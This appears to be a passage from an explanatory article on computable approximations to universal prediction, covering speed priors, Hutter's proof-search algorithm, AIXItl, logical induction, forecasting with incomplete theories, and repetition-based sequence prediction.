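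| Program | Steps so far | M | Variant by Filan and colleagues | Schmidhuber's prior (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26 | 72.7% | 79.3% | 94.0% |
| C | 26 | 18.2% | 19.8% | 5.9% |
| D | 276 | 9.1% | 0.9% | 0.1% |

Dividing by the running time makes the prior computable. With M, a program that is still running might add its full weight at any later time, but with the variant, the amount it can still add shrinks as it runs. If D had run for a million steps without printing its 27th zero, it could add at most one part in 16 million. Very long programs cannot add much either, because a machine takes at least *k* steps to read *k* bits. The agent can therefore stop once the programs still running could change its estimate only slightly, whether or not any of them would have halted.

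Filan and colleagues prove that their variant learns any sequence that a program can compute in polynomial time, meaning that printing the first *n* values takes at most a constant times some fixed power of *n*. The variant's number of errors in the first *n* predictions grows only logarithmically with *n*. The variant also works for random sources whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time. In that case, it may make more errors than a predictor that uses the source's true probabilities, but the excess grows at most like √(*n* log *n*).

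Schmidhuber's prior has the same logarithmic bound for sequences without randomness, but Filan and colleagues suspect that it has no comparable guarantee for random sources. A program that reproduces *n* coin flips must contain about *n* bits, and each bit counts twice under this prior. The resulting bound on the extra loss can grow in proportion to *n*, which is too weak to be useful to the agent.

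Schmidhuber's prior, however, takes much less computation. Leaving out smaller terms, the worst-case bound for a string of 27 values is about 1.9 × 10¹⁸ steps, or 60 years at a billion steps per second. For the variant, the bound is a number with more than 40 million digits. Easy data take fewer steps. Because A prints zeros so quickly, about 426,000 steps are enough to find Schmidhuber's probability for 27 zeros to within 1%. On any sequence that a program can compute in polynomial time, Schmidhuber's prior also takes polynomial time, while the best known bound for the variant is exponential.

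Neither prior is computable in polynomial time on all data. The proof adds a time limit to Putnam's construction. If a program could compute the predictions in polynomial time, the sequence of reversed predictions would also be computable in polynomial time, so the agent would have to learn it. But the agent cannot learn this sequence, because each term contradicts its prediction. For the variant, a program can compute the sequence in doubly exponential time.

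Speed priors therefore make an assumption about the world. The variant assigns a combined probability of at most 1/*t* to all the strings that no program can print within *t* steps. The mathematics does not support this assumption, but an agent that could never finish computing a slower world loses little by making it. The assumption is still weaker than the one in a 1989 method by Vladimir Vovk, which runs in polynomial time but requires the user to choose the polynomial in advance, and can miss any pattern that needs more time than that polynomial allows.

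### Programs with a proven time bound

An agent can also look for a proof that a program is correct and fast before spending much time on it. Hutter's algorithm takes a specification of a problem, which can be a slow program that solves it, and looks for faster programs that provably compute the same function. It does three things in parallel:

- It spends 10% of its time going through all possible proofs, and keeps each program with a proof that it meets the specification within a stated time bound.
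- It spends another 10% computing these time bounds for the current input.
- It spends the remaining 80% running the program with the lowest bound so far, for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, restarting each time with whichever program is then the best.

If some program has a provable time bound, Hutter's algorithm takes at most five times that bound, plus a multiple of the time needed to compute the bound, plus a constant. For example, suppose some program can provably multiply two *n* × *n* matrices in about *n*² log *n* steps. Even if nobody knows the program or the proof, Hutter's algorithm would be only about five times slower for large enough matrices. *The New AI* gives the slowdown as a factor of 1 + *ε*, but the 2002 proof gives 5 and reduces it only to 4 + *ε*.

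The added constant makes the algorithm impractical. It is roughly 80 × 2ᴸ × *L*², where *L* is the length in bits of the shortest proof about *p*. A proof of only 1,000 bits makes the constant more than 10³⁰⁸ steps. Hutter calls the constants tremendous and treats the result partly as a warning about theorems that hide them.

The algorithm also misses programs that are fast and correct but have no proof. Suppose the specification is D. If the Collatz conjecture is true, A computes the same function much faster. But a proof that A and D compute the same function would also prove the conjecture. The algorithm cannot use A until it finds such a proof, and it will never find one if the conjecture is true but unprovable in the chosen system.

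Without the proof requirement, the theorem would be false. By Manuel Blum's speed-up theorem, some problems have no fastest program, because for every program that solves them there is a much faster one. Hutter's algorithm avoids this result by considering only programs with proofs. Peter van Emde Boas pointed out that the algorithm itself cannot be proved correct within the system, because such a proof would also prove the system consistent, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out a proof of consistency from within.

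### Time-bounded AIXI

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* uses proofs to construct a computable version of AIXI, called AIXI*tl*, where *t* limits the steps a program may take per action and *l* limits its length. Each candidate program outputs an action and an estimate of the value it will achieve, as measured by AIXI's mixture. A useless program could be selected by always giving the maximum estimate. The agent therefore accepts a program only if a proof of at most a fixed length shows that its estimate never exceeds its true value.

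Before each action, the agent runs every accepted program for up to *t* steps. A program that does not finish in time gets a claim of 0. The agent then takes the action with the highest claim, so its claim is always at least as high as that of any accepted program within the limits.

This method can approach AIXI's value because a program can approximate that value from below. A candidate program can run the approximation for a fixed number of steps and output the estimate it has reached, which is never too high. As the limits increase, the highest of these estimates approach the best possible value.

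Each action takes about 2ˡ × *t* steps, or 1.3 × 10³³ for programs of *l* = 100 bits and *t* = 1,000 steps. Searching for the proofs beforehand takes much longer, because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program.

AIXI*tl* misses a good policy if the program that carries it out cannot produce a high claim in time, or if the program's claims are true but have no short proof. The earlier example offered a choice between a sure reward of 1/2 and a test action that gives 1 if some program halts. If the program is D on input 27, a candidate can justify the test action by running D for 111 steps. If the program halts only after 10¹⁰⁰ steps and no short proof shows that it does, no candidate can justify the test action, and the agent takes the sure reward.

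*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* also points out that the agent may switch policies at a bad moment. Chess players usually find it hard to take over someone else's game halfway through, and a program that would have won by playing the whole game may do badly when it takes over from another program.

### A market in mathematical claims

An agent that demands a proof ignores weaker evidence. D has halted on every input anyone has tried, but AIXI*tl* cannot use this as a reason to expect D to halt on the next. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives a computable method that can learn from such evidence. The method assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language, including "D halts on input 27", and revises these probabilities at each time step while another program lists theorems.

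The method treats probabilities as prices. For a sentence with a probability of 70%, a share that pays one dollar if the sentence is true costs 70 cents. A trader is a program that computes what to buy and sell on day *n* in time polynomial in *n*. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A logical inductor is an agent whose prices no such trader can exploit.

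To construct one, the agent first needs a list of all traders. It can produce this list by going through every pair of a program and a polynomial time limit, as with other time-bounded families. A program that does not finish in time makes no trade that day.

The agent then combines the traders into one. Trader *k* joins on day *k*, later traders have less weight, and a budget limits how much each can lose. The agent searches for prices at which the combined trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day *n*, whichever sentences turn out to be true. Such prices exist because traders must vary their trades continuously with the prices. For example, if the combined trader buys below 80 cents and sells above, it does neither at exactly 80 cents. The combined trader's total gain over all days is less than one dollar, so neither it nor any trader in it can exploit the market.

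*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that prices no trader can exploit must reflect every pattern a trader could detect, because otherwise a trader could keep making money from the pattern. Several results about halting follow from this.

| Sentence on day *n* | What happens to its probability |
|---|---|
| D halts on input *n* | Approaches 1 if the Collatz conjecture is true |
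| C halts on input *n* + 26 | Approaches 0 |
| A program that never halts will halt within *f*(*n*) steps, for some computable *f* | Approaches 0 |
| This sentence has a probability below 1/2 on day *n* | Approaches 1/2 |

The result about D holds as long as D halts on each input and a program can write down the sentences quickly, even without a proof of the conjecture. The same result holds for programs that take far longer to halt than the agent could wait. The third row applies even if no proof shows that the program runs forever. The agent may never become sure that the program will not halt, but it learns not to expect the program to halt within any computable time limit.

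The agent may still never become certain that D is total. If the axioms can neither prove nor refute the conjecture, the agent's probability for it settles strictly between 0 and 1, however many inputs the agent has checked. Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method with consistent limiting probabilities can always become certain of a general claim by seeing all its instances. Always reaching certainty this way would require the rule that Mercier and colleagues examine.

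The agent cannot learn the pattern in the last row of the table. Traders would buy such a sentence if the agent gave it a low probability, because it would then be true, and sell it if the probability were high, because it would then be false. The price therefore settles so close to one half that no trader can predict which side it will be on. After day *n*, a program can easily check whether that day's sentence was true, but the agent never gets better at predicting the next one.

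Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's limiting probabilities give every finite sequence of 0s and 1s at least a fixed positive fraction of the probability that M gives it. The limiting probabilities of a sequence's two one-bit continuations add up to the probability of the sequence itself, while M's can add up to less. The limiting probabilities are uncomputable, but the inductor can compute its prices on any given day.

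For an agent with deadlines, the main weakness is speed. No computable function can take any provable sentence and any level below 100% and give a day after which the sentence's price stays above that level. Such a function would let a program decide which sentences are provable. For any sentence, the program would search for a proof and for a price that was too low after the given day. It would always find one or the other, because the price of an unprovable sentence settles below 100%.

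The guarantees also do not apply to any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that an agent could set every price to 0 on day 23 and still satisfy the definition. An agent that has to predict the 27th value therefore has no guarantee about that prediction. They describe their algorithm as theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical.

### Theories that leave some values open

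A theory of a sequence can cover only part of it, just as a trader can bet on some sentences and ignore the rest. In the earlier example of two devices, every second value repeats the one before it, while the other values may follow no computable rule. A theory that covers only the repeats is correct and useful, but it does not give a probability for the whole sequence, so an ordinary mixture cannot include it.

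In 2017 Vanessa Kosoy developed a method of forecasting with incomplete theories. An incomplete theory is a set of probability distributions, such as all those where every second value repeats the one before it. If the true source belongs to one of the sets on the agent's list, the forecasts converge to that set, though in a weaker sense than a Bayesian mixture converges to a true theory. The agent can therefore learn the repeats even if the first device's digits are uncomputable, a case in which M may fail.

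C also makes more sense as an incomplete theory. It predicts twenty-six zeros and makes no predictions after that, so the lack of a prediction at position 27 is not an error. But the agent learns nothing about values that none of its theories predict. If no theory on its list covers the first device's digits, the method gives no guarantee about them, even if they follow a simple rule.

### Networks trained on random programs

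An agent can do most of the computation in advance instead of running many programs for each prediction. In 2024 Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the output of randomly generated programs, stopping each program after a fixed number of steps. A program like C then contributes the output it produced before it got stuck. A network that predicted such data perfectly would compute a time-limited version of M. Larger networks generally did better, and training on random programs also helped with some other prediction tasks. In 2025 Peter Bloem extended the approach to real data and found that networks learned from it faster after training on random computation.

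A trained network does a fixed amount of computation for each prediction, so it always answers on time. It fails on the sequence that Putnam's construction produces, and it is also likely to fail on patterns that take more steps to compute than it has. The theory describes what perfect training would achieve but does not bound the errors of an actual network.

### Fast prediction of repetitive data

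Kosoy (2026), in *Stringological sequence prediction I*, notes that proven error bounds for deep learning are still rare. Kosoy's March 2026 algorithms are fast and have such bounds, but only for highly repetitive data. The main example, Lempel-Ziv Plurality, divides data the same way as a well-known compression method.

The algorithm splits the sequence into pieces, each either a new symbol or the longest copy of something that began earlier. To predict the next value, it finds all earlier places where the current piece occurs and chooses the value that followed most often. A sequence of zeros has only two pieces, a single 0 and then a copy that keeps growing. The algorithm can be wrong at the first two positions, but after that every earlier occurrence of the current piece is followed by another 0.

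Within each piece, this method is the halving algorithm, with earlier places in the sequence as the theories. It therefore makes at most *m*(1 + log₂ *n*) errors in total on a sequence of *n* values divided into *m* pieces.

The bound is useful for sequences with hierarchical structure, where large parts consist of smaller parts that recur. The Fibonacci word, for example, starts from the strings 0 and 01, and each later string is the previous string followed by the one before it, giving 010, 01001, 01001010 and so on. The first million values split into about 30 pieces, so the algorithm makes at most about 630 errors. It stores the pieces instead of the full history, and its time per prediction is at most polynomial in the size of this compressed record.

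For a sequence of coin flips, by contrast, the number of pieces is typically about *n*/log₂ *n*, and the bound allows an error at nearly every position. This loses nothing with real coin flips, because nobody can predict them. The binary digits of π also seem to have few long repeats, but a short program computes them quickly. The algorithm would probably mispredict about half of them, while Levin search and the speed priors could in principle find the program.
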